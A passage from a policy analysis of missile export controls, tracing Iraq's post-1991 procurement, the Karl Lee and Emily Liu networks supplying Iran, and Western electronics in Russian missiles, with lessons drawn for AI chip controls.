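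Russian investigators treated the gyroscopes as scrap metal and closed the case without prosecuting anyone. Russia had endorsed the embargo on Iraq but passed no regulation against violating it until November 1997. The last instruments reached Amman on 18 August 1995, the same month that the MTCR's members agreed to admit Russia.

### Buying abroad after 1998

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in 1998, and the inspectors left that December. Iraq's state arms organisation, the Military Industrialization Commission, then expanded its buying through front companies with branches at home and abroad, with help from the intelligence service. In its comments on the Survey Group's report, UNMOVIC (2004) said it had itself found much the same network of trading firms, supplier chains, bank accounts and transport companies.

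The most important purchase was engines from the SA-2, a Soviet air-defence missile. Iraq bought about 280 from a Polish company, some second-hand or damaged, and at least one shipment came through the Syrian port of Tartus. About 100 more came from Russia or Belarus, reportedly through Sudan and Syria. The total of 380 matches what Iraq declared to the UN, but UNMOVIC noted that the Survey Group had also reported a figure of more than 680.

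Iraq had less success with guidance equipment. Jordan stopped three guidance sets on their way from a Russian expert's firm. Iraq ordered and received three more, which engineers sent to a plant to be copied, but the copying had not succeeded when the war began. Iraq also paid about $180,000 for Chinese gyroscopes and accelerometers that never worked because the packages were incomplete. It reached agreements with North Korea on guidance parts and discussed a missile with a range of 1,300 km, but the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that North Korea delivered a missile.

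Iraq found it easier to bring in Russian engineers, whom it hired from September 1998 for $2,000 a month in cash. They reviewed designs, drew up plans and kept advising Iraq after they went home. The former head of the Military Industrialization Commission said that UN inspectors failed to notice some of them during a site visit in 2002. Iraq also got help with propellant from an Indian company, NEC Engineers, which worked on two plants for making ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of solid rocket fuel. Indian authorities arrested its director in 2003. One Iraqi official said that other propellant ingredients came from firms in France, Italy, Japan and the United States, all MTCR members, but the Survey Group could not confirm this.

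Iraq also repaired equipment that UNSCOM had recorded as destroyed. Inspectors had disabled some of the Condor II machinery without destroying it, and Iraqi technicians got at least one of the two large propellant mixers working again. One official said they used it for about two months in 2002 and then destroyed it before the inspectors came back.

### Al Samoud 2

Al Samoud 2, the missile that used the Polish engines, shows how much faster Iraq worked without inspectors. Its predecessor, Al Samoud, grew out of a design that Iraq began in 1993 within the UN limits. That missile, 500 mm wide, was unstable in flight and never succeeded. In June 2001 Iraq's arms minister approved a version 760 mm wide, despite Ekeus's letter. This version, Al Samoud 2, first flew that August and reached the army in December.

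Iraqi engineers said they had widened the missile to make it stable. The new diameter also let them reuse airframe parts from a cruise missile, which saved time. The Iraq Survey Group thought stability was probably a pretext for adding fuel. The body was also wide enough for two engines side by side, but UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) says inspectors found no sign of work on such a version.

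Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002. In its declaration that December, Iraq admitted that Al Samoud 2 had flown more than 150 km in at least 13 tests. UNMOVIC stopped the flights and asked a panel of foreign missile experts to assess the design. In February 2003 the panel concluded that the missile exceeded the 150 km limit. The inspectors began destroying the missiles in early March and had destroyed 72 missiles and three launchers when they withdrew in mid-March. Another 25 missiles, 38 warheads and 326 engines remained. Iraq fired about five Al Samoud 2s at the invading forces before recalling the missile because of failures.

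### What held Iraq back

In 1987 Iraq had a missile that could fly 650 km, but in 2003 its best missiles exceeded the 150 km limit by only a few tens of kilometres. Bombing, poverty, the embargo and inspections all contributed to this decline, and the evidence is good enough to estimate roughly how much each contributed.

War damage mattered most in the first years. Coalition aircraft hit much of Iraq's missile industry, and rebuilding it took time and money. But many missiles and some important machinery survived the bombing, and inspectors then destroyed or disabled them.

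Lost oil revenue probably held back Iraq's missile programs less than it appears. Even in late 1995, when the economy was at its worst, Iraq gave these programs priority. It had more money after it accepted the UN's Oil-for-Food program in 1996, which let it sell oil to pay for civilian goods. Iraq began a new solid-fuel missile, Al Fat'h, in June 1997, while inspectors were still there. But most of the large foreign contracts came after the inspectors left, as did the known designs for missiles with ranges of 500 and 1,000 km, so money alone does not explain the change.

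The embargo's effect is clearest in the parts that Iraq could not make. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that by the end of the 1990s Iraq could design and build most of a missile except for complete liquid-fuel engines and guidance systems. Before imported engines and instruments arrived, engineers had to strip them from about 180 of Iraq's own SA-2s. The army received Al Fat'h without guidance because Iraq could not find a suitable system. The planned guided version was meant to land half its shots within 150 metres of the target, compared with a requirement of 750 metres for the unguided one. Monthly output of Al Samoud 2 also rose and fell with the supply of imported components. The embargo thus reduced the quality and number of Iraq's missiles even when it was poorly enforced.

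Inspection had its own effect, and the best evidence comes from the weeks before inspectors returned in 2002. Iraq abandoned a project to turn SA-2s into 250 km missiles, stopped work on a 1,000 km cruise missile and put the missile's airframes into storage. It also destroyed documents on other long-range designs. The embargo and Iraq's revenue had changed little in those weeks, but the United States was threatening to invade, which gave Iraq another reason to appear compliant. Inspectors also made ordinary production harder. Because of the 210-litre limit on mixers, each Al Fat'h motor needed five batches of propellant, and in 2003 Iraq was still having trouble making good motors that way.

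The long-range designs were still far from becoming weapons. Iraq tried to make a large motor casing from a section of an unfinished giant gun, but technicians could not weld the ends on. An official thought the cruise missile was three to five years from completion. UNMOVIC warned that much of the Survey Group's information about these projects came from conflicting interviews. The Survey Group believed that Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild his weapons programs once the embargo ended, with missiles among the priorities. UNMOVIC pointed out that the Survey Group had not considered how continued monitoring might have restrained Iraq after sanctions ended.

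### The price of the system

The UN could impose all this because Iraq had lost a war. The ceasefire obliged Iraq to admit inspectors, and the Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures and authorise force. Export controls do not give a supplier these powers in a buyer's country.

Even so, Iraq obstructed the work. It destroyed records, gave changing accounts of its programs and in the summer of 1995 threatened to end cooperation unless the council moved towards lifting sanctions. In 1993 it test-flew an undeclared missile while inspectors were in the country but before the cameras were running. UNSCOM spent $20 million to $25 million a year in cash, about a third of its total costs, and governments donated the rest as staff, equipment and aircraft. When Germany announced cuts to its aircraft from January 1996, UNSCOM warned that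 this would seriously damage its operations.

Iraq's secrecy also hid the fact that disarmament had largely worked. The Iraq Survey Group found an Iraqi document, apparently never given to the UN, that traced the Scuds by serial number. The group concluded that Iraq had kept no Scuds after 1991, although UNMOVIC noted that two of the 819 were still unaccounted for. Iraqi leaders had feared that full disclosure would show Iran how weak they were. According to NTI, the years without inspections did much to convince the George W. Bush administration that Iraq still had banned weapons.

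Iraqi civilians suffered most from the embargo. It covered nearly all trade, and Iraq gave up its long-range missiles mainly to end it, so the pressure on the missile program came partly from the damage to the whole economy. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated that half a million fewer young children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. That figure became the best-known charge against the sanctions. Surveys after 2003 found no comparable rise in child deaths, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the data behind UNICEF's estimate. The number of deaths is in doubt, but the embargo impoverished the country, and the Security Council created Oil-for-Food because Iraqis were short of food and medicine.

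## The Karl Lee network and Iran's missile materials

Unlike Iraq, Iran never had to admit missile inspectors. Many of its suppliers worked in China, where American officials could not arrest traders or close factories. The officials relied mainly on sanctions designations, which they used repeatedly against Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, a metals trader from the Chinese port of Dalian.

American officials sanctioned Lee or his companies in six years between 2004 and 2015, and prosecutors indicted him twice. He kept setting up new companies in response, so his case shows unusually clearly how designation affects an intermediary. Most of the detail comes from those officials and prosecutors, and no American court has tested it because Lee has never stood trial in the United States.

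### What Lee sold

Lee set up his first firm, LIMMT Economic and Trade, in 1998. It sold ordinary metals and minerals to commercial customers in many countries, and more specialised materials to companies belonging to the Defence Industries Organization, an arms manufacturer that Iran's defence ministry controls. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, described some of the shipments in an announcement in Iran Watch's *Indictment of a Chinese Citizen and his Company for Violation of Sanctions* (2009).

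Iran's orders from Karl Lee included 15,000 kg of an aluminium alloy that has almost no use outside long-range missiles, where a light structure adds range. Another order was for 24,500 kg of maraging steel, which is strong enough for thin-walled rocket casings and is also used in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Lee also sold more than 30,000 kg of tungsten-copper plates. Engineers use this combination for parts exposed to rocket exhaust because tungsten withstands the exhaust and copper carries heat away.

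Dense, fine-grained graphite is used in missile nozzles and nose tips, as is the carbon-carbon that Abdelkader Helmy exported for Condor II. Manufacturers make this kind, called isostatic graphite, in a special press. Category II of the MTCR annex covers certain graphites and the presses, as Krzyzaniak explains in *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (2023). Morgenthau's list also had 1,400 tonnes of ferro-manganese and 450 tonnes of furnace electrodes, which were harder to tie to missiles because both are ordinary supplies for a steel industry.

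Guidance parts would have been the most valuable. Morgenthau said that LIMMT had negotiated to supply 400 gyroscopes and 600 accelerometers. In 2011 Lee reportedly agreed to sell 1,500 such instruments to Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, an Iranian missile company. Iran Watch's *Li Fang Wei* estimates that 1,500 would be enough for about 500 missiles. Orlov and Potter's figures for the gyroscopes that Iraq bought in Moscow imply six instruments per missile, which would be enough for only 250. Neither account establishes how many instruments arrived.

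### New names after each listing

The State Department sanctioned LIMMT in 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014). The first penalty with documented consequences came on 13 June 2006, when the Treasury Department froze any assets LIMMT had in the United States and barred Americans, including American banks, from dealing with it. When a customer in Europe pays a firm in Dalian in dollars, the money normally passes through New York, because the firm's bank keeps dollars there in a correspondent account. After June 2006, American banks had to block any payment that carried LIMMT's name.

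Lee responded by doing business under other company names. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Designates Iranian Proliferation Network and Identifies New Aliases* quotes a message in which LIMMT asked a customer to pay a different company, "otherwise, the money can be blocked as of last time". LIMMT told another customer to assure American banks that the new company had nothing to do with LIMMT. The Treasury said that the name changes confused customers and caused LIMMT operational difficulties.

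LIMMT's use of other names was easy to see through, but it lasted almost three years. Prosecutors found dozens of payments made under those names between November 2006 and September 2008. Because LIMMT's civilian customers paid mostly in dollars and its Iranian military customers mainly in euros, the 2006 listing did the most damage to Lee's civilian business. Shipments to Iran continued with false end-user certificates, in which a buyer declares who will use the goods.

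In April 2009 the Treasury listed Lee, eight of his front companies and six Iranian firms. Lee then told customers of one listed company, Sino Metallurgy and Minmetals, to pay two unlisted ones, Sinotech Industry and MTTO. The Treasury did not list those two until five years later, when it named them and six more in *Treasury Targets Networks for Facilitating Iran's Ballistic Missile Procurement*. Officials said Lee had meanwhile used just two of these eight companies to send at least 23 shipments to Iran. Some paperwork also ran through third countries. Iran Watch's *Sinotech Dalian Carbon and Graphite Manufacturing Corporation* describes a January 2013 invoice for $1,145,000 of graphite electrodes, issued by a company in the United Arab Emirates.

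Ian Stewart and Daniel Salisbury, researchers at King's College London, traced the companies through Chinese registers for The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014). American prosecutors had collected 26 company names, but these belonged to only 12 registered firms, each of which used at least one of two shared contact addresses. Lee let the licences of some listed companies lapse and registered new companies soon after. From about 2008, when the Chinese authorities apparently barred him from founding companies, he registered them in the names of his mother, other relatives or possibly associates.

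The renaming also weakened American diplomacy. Several times, American officials asked China to act against firms that had already closed or had never existed. Chinese companies do not have to register an English name, so officials often worked from inconsistent transliterations. Stewart and Salisbury found that China had taken little or no action against Lee in ten years, although it claimed that several government departments were investigating.

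Lee also began to make goods himself. In 2009 his network invested $4 million in a company that Stewart and Salisbury believed owned a large graphite factory outside Dalian. Job advertisements suggested that he was starting to make fibre-optic gyroscopes. A trader who makes his own goods has fewer suppliers that anyone can warn or sanction.

### Two indictments

Morgenthau's April 2009 indictment had 118 counts. All but one accused Lee and LIMMT of falsifying business records, on the theory that each payment under another name put a false entry in a Manhattan bank's books. Clif Burns, an export lawyer, ridiculed the indictment in Export Law Blog's *The Biggest Publicity Stunt Since Elvis Joined the Army* (2009). The payments had gone to real accounts under their real names, he argued, and China would never extradite Lee. He thought the Treasury was right simply to keep adding the new names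 to its list. Morgenthau admitted that he might not be able to close Lee's factories but wanted to "shine a spotlight on his conduct". Burns was right about extradition, but his preferred remedy depended on the Treasury acting quickly, and it had taken nearly three years to add the first names.

Federal prosecutors tried again in April 2014, charging Lee with seven counts of sanctions violations, money laundering and fraud. The Justice Department alleged that since 2006 his front companies had made more than 165 U.S. dollar transactions worth over $8.5 million, an average of about $50,000 each. The Commerce Department put nine of Lee's suppliers on the Entity List, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction (Iran Watch's *Reward for Information on Li Fangwei* (2014)).

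A seizure announced at the same time probably hurt Lee more. The American government could not touch his accounts in China, but American law allowed it to take an equivalent sum from his banks' correspondent accounts in the United States, even though prosecutors had not accused the banks of any wrongdoing. Prosecutors seized $6.9 million this way, about four-fifths of the value of the dollar transactions they had counted. The Diplomat reported that trade with Iran had earned Lee $10 million between 2009 and 2013, so the loss was large. The seizure did not need Beijing's help, but it could only reach money from accounts that had dealt in dollars.

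Export Law Blog (2014) questioned whether a criminal case would add much, since the money was already gone. China rejected the charges. According to RFE/RL, foreign ministry spokesman Qin Gang said that China firmly opposed the use of American domestic law against Chinese companies.

The investigation had nearly failed. In testimony reproduced in Iran Watch's *Combating Illicit Financing by Anonymous Shell Companies (Excerpts)* (2019), the FBI said that untangling Lee's shell companies had taken many months. Most of the American banks involved had not collected basic information about the companies behind the payments. One bank had, although no law required it, and its records gave the investigators the lead they needed.

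### Whether the network runs without Lee

China may have jailed Lee in 2019. Krzyzaniak sets out the evidence, which is all circumstantial and comes mostly from a German documentary released in 2023. A neighbour in Dalian told the film-makers that Lee was in jail, and his older brother said he could not reach him. Somebody added an arrest to Lee's Chinese Wikipedia page, and the edit disappeared about half an hour later. American officials who had often spoken about Lee stopped at around the same time.

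Whatever happened to Lee, American prosecutors say his factory kept seeking Iranian business. In May 2023 they unsealed charges against Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of Sinotech Dalian Carbon and Graphite Manufacturing, which the Treasury had sanctioned in 2014. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Charged For Conspiring To Provide Materials* accuses Qiao of a scheme to supply Iran with isostatic graphite between March 2019 and September 2022. Qiao allegedly used Lee's old method, taking payment through Lexing International Trade, a company that nobody had publicly linked to the network.

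The indictment in *United States of America v. Xiangjiang Qiao* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023) describes two small transfers, of $6,255 and $8,840, from a bank account in New York. Prosecutors call the buyer a "purported Iranian entity" and say that Qiao believed the graphite was going to Iran. These details suggest that the buyer may have been part of an undercover operation, though prosecutors have not said so. In that case, the charges would show that Qiao was willing to sell, but not that Iran received any graphite.

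Krzyzaniak concludes that the network is still active. Lee's younger brother, Li Fangdong, who manages the factory and owns 76 percent of it, reportedly told the film-makers that it was running. A satellite image from October 2021 shows a truck at the raw materials store. But two months earlier the film-makers had walked in through an open gate and found rusted machinery, weathered graphite rods and no people. Chinese records from 2023 list at least eight employees, which is very few for an 80,000-square-metre site if the number is close to complete. The evidence fits a family business that has continued without its founder's involvement but has shrunk, though it does not show whether sanctions, Lee's possible arrest or Iran's choice of other sellers caused the decline.

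### Emily Liu's network

Lee mostly sold Chinese materials, so American law could reach him only through his dollar transactions. Baoxia Liu, also known as Emily Liu, bought American parts and sent them to Iran through China. Her use of American parts gave American officials many more chances to stop her. Prosecutors say she did this from May 2007 until at least July 2020.

According to Cheng's *Case Study on smuggling sensitive U.S.-origin items through Chinese front companies* (2024), fifteen American companies sold to her network. The orders included integrated circuits, resistors, connectors, digital compasses and a multi-filament winder, which can make rocket casings. The two Iranian buyers were Shiraz Electronics Industries, which makes radars and missile guidance equipment, and Rayan Roshd Afzar, which makes parts for drones.

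An American exporter has to file the name of the end user before shipping, and Liu's group supplied false names. Cheng argues that the system depends too much on honesty. She suggests that officials reject any declaration that names a shipping or trading company as the end user, since such a company plainly isn't one. The sellers could also have noticed that several of the front companies had little or no presence online, and that two shared an Iranian director who also chaired Rayan Roshd Afzar.

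The Treasury sanctioned Liu and three of her companies in July 2017. Two of the companies later dissolved, but her relatives continued the business, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*. Her brother-in-law, Hou Xueyuan, set up Micro Device in 2024 to keep supplying Shiraz. American prosecutors made their charges against Liu and three associates public in January 2024, and all four were still at large that August.

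Other Iranian buyers rebuilt their supply networks in the same way. In February 2024 the Treasury sanctioned a group of Hong Kong companies that bought parts for PKGB, an Iranian firm supplying the drone program. It later imposed sanctions over PKGB's efforts to replace them with new front companies.

For both Lee and Liu, the useful life of a front company depended on how long American officials took to name it.

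| Front company | Network | In use | First named by US officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMMT's first aliases | Lee | by November 2006 | April 2009 |
| Sinotech Industry and MTTO | Lee | from 2009 | April 2014 |
| Tereal | Lee | from 2013 | April 2014 |
| Lexing | Lee | by September 2020 | May 2023 |
| Innovia | Liu | founded 2017 | October 2025 |
| Micro Device | Liu | founded 2024 | October 2025 |

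The listing delays range from about a year to eight years. A new company costs little to register, so a listing that comes years later blocks a company that has already served its purpose. If officials cut the delay to a few months, customers would have to keep changing whom they paid, and Lee's customers found even one change confusing.

### Listing addresses instead of names

Hong Kong firms called company secretaries incorporate companies for clients, prepare their annual returns and often lend them an office address, mostly for lawful purposes. In June 2024 BIS began adding such addresses to the Entity List, starting with eight that it linked to the diversion of goods to Russia. Under the rule announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024), any company that buys or receives controlled American goods at a listed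 address faces the restriction, whatever its name. The Wisconsin Project cites an estimate that more than 1,400 companies were using the sixteen addresses that BIS had listed by the end of that year.

The first listings aimed at Iran came in October 2025. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 26 companies and other parties, along with three addresses tied to Liu's network. Two were Rooms 1605 and 1605A of the Ho King Commercial Centre, a Kowloon office block that contains five of the eighteen listed addresses in Hong Kong. Company secretaries there had served Liu's network since 2014.

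Company secretaries can move too. One, Tenyan, left its office in the same building about a month after BIS listed it. HK Jinzhong, which worked for Liu's brother-in-law, had left Room 1605 nine months before BIS listed that address. But Jinzhong resigned as secretary to Micro Device and to a shipping company about a month after the Treasury sanctioned each one, so the sanctions did affect whom it was willing to serve.

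The Wisconsin Project recommends listing the new addresses as the secretaries move. Officials would still be reacting to the networks, but each listing would cover many companies at once and give the secretaries a reason to check their clients. This could help against networks like Liu's and the shell companies that buy Nvidia chips for China. It would have done little to stop Lee's graphite shipments, which came from Dalian and were not subject to American export rules.

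### The rule on affiliates

In September 2025 BIS tried to close another gap. Listing a company had not automatically covered the companies it owned. The Affiliates Rule extended the licence requirement to any firm at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, as the law-firm blog International Trade Insights (2025) explained. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the bureau was "closing the loopholes". Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, found that several companies BIS listed that October had majority-owned subsidiaries the list did not name.

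The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension, which was still in force in early December 2026, until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. On the day BIS published the extension, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, citing the latest trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). The rule has become something to bargain with, much as American satellite launches were in the 1990s.

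Even if it were in force, the rule would probably do little against a network like Lee's. It covers companies that a listed party owns on paper, but Lee put his companies in other people's names. His brother, for example, owns most of the graphite factory. Officials would have to identify and list each relative before the rule covered that relative's firms.

### What the imports did for Iran's missiles

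Iran kept building missiles throughout. By 2025 it could in theory hit targets accurately at up to 2,000 km, and it had launched satellites on both liquid-fuel and solid-fuel rockets, according to Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025). Without sanctions it might have built more missiles sooner. The documents on Lee and Liu contain evidence of added cost and inconvenience, but no estimate of delay like the one CIA analysts made for Condor II.

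The effect of denying Iran foreign goods depends on whether it needs them to make missiles at all or only to make them faster. Cheng argues that they are necessary, because Iran relies on smuggling for advanced Western parts that it cannot produce. The Wisconsin Project agrees that Iran's drones and missiles still depend on foreign electronics. Liu's long career supports this view, since Iran is unlikely to have bought switches and resistors through Chinese front companies for thirteen years if its own factories could make equally good ones.

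For materials, imports look more like a way to speed up Iran's own production. Lee made a down payment for an Iranian company on a production line for aramid fibre, a light, strong material used in rocket casings. A country that owns such a line no longer has to smuggle in the fibre. Iran had done the same with whole missiles when it bought production technology from North Korea.

The trade in propellant chemicals supports the same conclusion. Chemical plants can turn sodium perchlorate into ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of solid fuel. In 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a network that had bought sodium perchlorate in China for Iran, along with dioctyl sebacate, an additive that keeps solid fuel flexible (Iran Watch's *New Sanctions Targeting Iran's Ballistic Missile Program*). One Chinese plant had shipped sodium chlorate, the raw material for sodium perchlorate, and GovConExec noted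 that it shared staff with another supplier. A buyer that orders materials from this early in the production chain probably has its own plants to process them. If so, stopping the shipments would limit how many motors Iran could fill in a month but not end its ability to make them.

That limit matters most when Iran has losses to replace. Iran used up much of its missile stock retaliating for Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, and the strikes destroyed much of its air defence. The war of 2026 has made the effect of export controls even harder to isolate, because bombing and missile launches also reduce Iran's stock.

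UN sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September 2025, and the Treasury has since added its own to support them (Iran Watch's *Treasury Disrupts Iran's Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks*). UN sanctions also bind China, so in principle they could stop sales that American listings cannot, but they failed to do so last time. Shahid Bagheri was already under UN sanctions in 2011, when Lee reportedly agreed to sell it the 1,500 gyroscopes and accelerometers. A senior American official said that Lee was still supplying Iran's missile makers in March 2014.

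## Western electronics in Russian missiles since 2022

Russia, unlike Iran, has designed and built its own missiles for decades, and it has belonged to the MTCR since 1995. Yet its missiles also contain American, European and Asian chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most of the countries that design those chips banned their sale to Russia. The chips are mass-produced and pass through distributors and resellers, as many of Nvidia's do, so this case resembles AI chip controls more closely than any earlier one. The data are also better, because Ukraine collects the wreckage and economists have studied the trade figures.

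### What the chips do in a Kh-101

The Kh-101 is a bomber-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 3,500 km. Small navigation errors build up over a flight of several hours, so the missile must keep updating its position. Inertial sensors measure its movements, a satellite receiver fixes its position, and an on-board computer corrects the course. Other chips process signals or supply each circuit board with steady power.

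Investigators who examined wreckage in July 2022 found identical foreign components in the satellite receivers of several Russian cruise missiles, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022). They also found that the Kh-101 shares part of its computer with a Russian attack helicopter. By then they had counted more than 650 component models from 144 non-Russian manufacturers.

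None of this work needs an advanced chip. *Missile Kh-101* (2024), an entry in a catalogue kept by Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, shows an American programmable chip from 2009 on one of the missile's computer boards. Buyers configure such chips after purchase, so the maker cannot tell from an order whether a chip will run a factory machine or a missile. Some of the American parts in the wreckage are classed as low-technology goods, which exporters can send to most countries without a licence.

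Manufacturers have little control over where such parts go. When investigators traced a relay from a North Korean missile to a European company in January 2025, the company said it mass-produced the part without serial numbers, sold it through many distributors, and could not track later sales, some of which were online. Few exporters had reason to treat these parts as sensitive before 2022.

### How investigators read the wreckage

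When a part carries a company's mark, the investigators ask that company who bought it, as they did with the North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv. They sent more than 1,500 such requests about Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons between February 2022 and April 2025, according to IISS. Many of the answers led to the same few large distributors, and diversion typically happened at that level or further down the supply chain. The investigators found no evidence that manufacturers had sold missile parts directly to Russia since the invasion. Some of the parts were counterfeit, so the company named on a part had not always made it.

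Published counts of foreign parts in a Kh-101 missile vary widely. CEPA's *Western Chips Power Russia's War* gives 31. Ukraine's security service found 59 in the missile that struck Kyiv's Okhmatdyt hospital in July 2024 and says others contain up to 250, according to Online.UA's *Russian X-101 missile contains up to 250 foreign-made electronic components*. These totals are a poor guide to how much Russia depends on imports, because wreckage survives in different states and counting methods differ. A pooled sample of 3,211 components from Russian missiles and drones is more useful. About 53 percent of the missile parts were foreign, 36 percent were Russian, and the rest were of unknown origin. Only 7 percent of the drone parts were Russian.

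Production dates are more informative than counts. Each Kh-101 has a 13-digit production code that shows roughly when it left the factory. Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) reports that of two missiles that hit Kyiv on 23 November 2022, one dated from July to September of that year and the other from October or November. Missiles that Russia had fired earlier that year dated from 2018 and 2019. Conflict Armament Research documented seven more missiles in November 2023, and Russia had fired six of them within three months of making them.

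Russian factories were therefore still producing cruise missiles nine months into the embargo. Conflict Armament Research says the short time between production and use probably means that the supply of components was strained. But Russia may only have used up its older missiles and been firing new ones as fast as it could make them, which would keep that time short at almost any rate of production.

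A chip's date code can show whether it left the factory after the ban. In April 2023, investigators reported that Russian Lancet drones contained Western chips made in August 2022, the first they had found from after the invasion, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv's frustration boils as flow of Western chips for Russian missiles continues*. But in a Kh-69 cruise missile that Russia built in spring 2024, 29 percent of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those made in 2023.

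This could mean that Russia had replaced foreign chips with its own, or only that the newest parts in a missile tend to be local because foreign chips take longer to arrive and Russia had stockpiled them. Later finds suggest that replacement has not gone very far. Kyiv Post's *Russian Missiles Used in Deadly Kyiv Strike Contained Newly Made Western Components* reports that a Kh-101 that killed at least 24 people in Kyiv in May 2026 was built that year and contained more than 100 Western components. UNITED24 Media's *US Chips Found in Russia's New Izdeliye-30 Cruise Missile* reports that a new type of cruise missile, which Russia fired at Kharkiv in March 2026, also had American, European and Taiwanese parts. Its designers apparently still expected to be able to buy such parts.

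### The bans and the list of fifty codes

Russia is a member of the MTCR, which decides by consensus, so it could have blocked any joint action there. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others instead formed a separate coalition, which has 39 countries. Western sanctions after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 had mainly targeted its oil and gas industry, but the bans of 2022 were meant to weaken Russia's army. The bans covered goods that had made up 36 percent of Russia's imports by value.

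Coalition governments then agreed on a Common High Priority List of customs codes for the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. They expanded it from 45 codes to 50 in February 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Blocks Exports, Warns Businesses in Expanding Sanctions Against Russia*. Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits, which Russia has little ability to make. Lower tiers cover other electronics, bearings and optics, and machines for making and testing parts.

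Governments use the list to make sellers and customs officers look harder at certain shipments. It does not ban anything itself, because other rules already cover these goods. British officials have asked exporters to prove that they checked their buyers or face prosecution. When the investigators compared the list with the parts from three types of weapon, fewer than 10 percent of the parts fell outside it. But customs codes are broad, and one code covers all processors and controllers, whatever they are for. IISS considers it a bigger weakness that factories outside the coalition make many of the simpler items.

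Governments also designated traders in third countries, with delays like those in the Karl Lee case. JSC Morion makes oscillators, which keep time for electronics, and investigators have found them in several Russian missiles. The United States sanctioned Morion in October 2024 and the European Union did so in February 2025. In September 2025 it was still importing parts through a Chinese company that was under American sanctions but not European ones. BIS began listing shared Hong Kong office addresses in 2024 to deal with this kind of substitution.

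### The shortage of 2022 and the recovery

Russia had prepared for a cut-off. Its imports of Tier 1 chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study by the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics.

After the invasion, Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell to well under half their earlier level. The Bank of Finland (2022) found in August that technology imports had dropped substantially even from China, Malaysia, Vietnam and Mexico, which had imposed no sanctions. Sellers there were probably waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the bans.

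The shortage lasted less than a year. Chinese sales recovered by late 2022, and China's share of the high-priority goods rose from 25–30 percent before the war to about 75 percent. The stockpiled chips would have covered part of the gap, so the shortage at missile factories may have been smaller than the fall in recorded trade.

Estimates of the recovery depend on the data used. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers must add up other countries' reported sales to Russia or use unofficially obtained Russian customs records. Using the first method, Risinger and colleagues find that imports of high-priority goods stayed at less than half their earlier value for an extended period. But a study by the Brussels think tank Bruegel puts these imports at $12.5 billion in 2023, only 2 percent below the pre-war level, according to FREE Network, which publishes economic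 policy briefs. Bruegel's total comes from more than a million transactions.

Bruegel's figure is probably closer to the truth for 2023. Risinger and colleagues themselves warn that comparing with transaction records shows substantial underreporting, notably by China and Hong Kong. However, both figures are in dollars, and prices had risen, so Russia was getting fewer goods for its money.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study for the French research centre CEPII, compares Russia's imports in 2021 and 2023 product by product. It counts a product as replaced if extra sales by non-sanctioning countries made up for everything the sanctioning countries had stopped selling. By this test, Russia replaced 37 percent of all sanctioned products but 73 percent of those on the high-priority list.

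Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) give the most careful estimate of the damage in *Trade sanctions*, which combines customs data with company accounts, rail shipments and government contracts. They compared sanctioned with unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion, which helps to separate the effect of the bans from that of the war. Imports of sanctioned goods from sanctioning countries fell by 55 percent. After rerouting and replacement, total imports of those goods were still down 27 percent through 2023. Russian firms that had relied on them lost 14 percent of their output, and firms in the military supply chain suffered similar declines. Imports of high-priority goods recovered better than the rest, as one would expect when a government at war decides what to buy first.

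### New routes for old suppliers

China replaced some Western goods with its own and resold others. By 2023, Chinese suppliers had almost entirely replaced Western ones for static converters, which change one form of electric power into another, but not for processors or most other integrated circuits. Hong Kong became the main supplier of those chips, which may still be mostly Western ones that traders there resell. Re: Russia, which analyses the Russian economy, found that China had shipped $828 million of semiconductors to Russia, about 90 percent of the imports it counted, but was the known country of origin for only $247 million.

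The Russian company KB Navis makes a satellite receiver for the Kh-101 and other missiles. Before the invasion, it bought navigation equipment through a European subsidiary. Those purchases stopped immediately after February 2022, and its trade with a company in China grew sharply.

Smaller countries also joined the trade. Turkish sales of sanctioned products to Russia more than tripled between 2021 and 2023, and Armenian sales grew elevenfold, though both remained much smaller than China's. Malaysia's monthly sales of bearings, optics and similar parts to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell below $1 million for most of 2025. Researchers cannot measure resale through Hong Kong or Turkey precisely, because both import far more Western electronics for their own use than Russia could buy.

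### Pressure on banks

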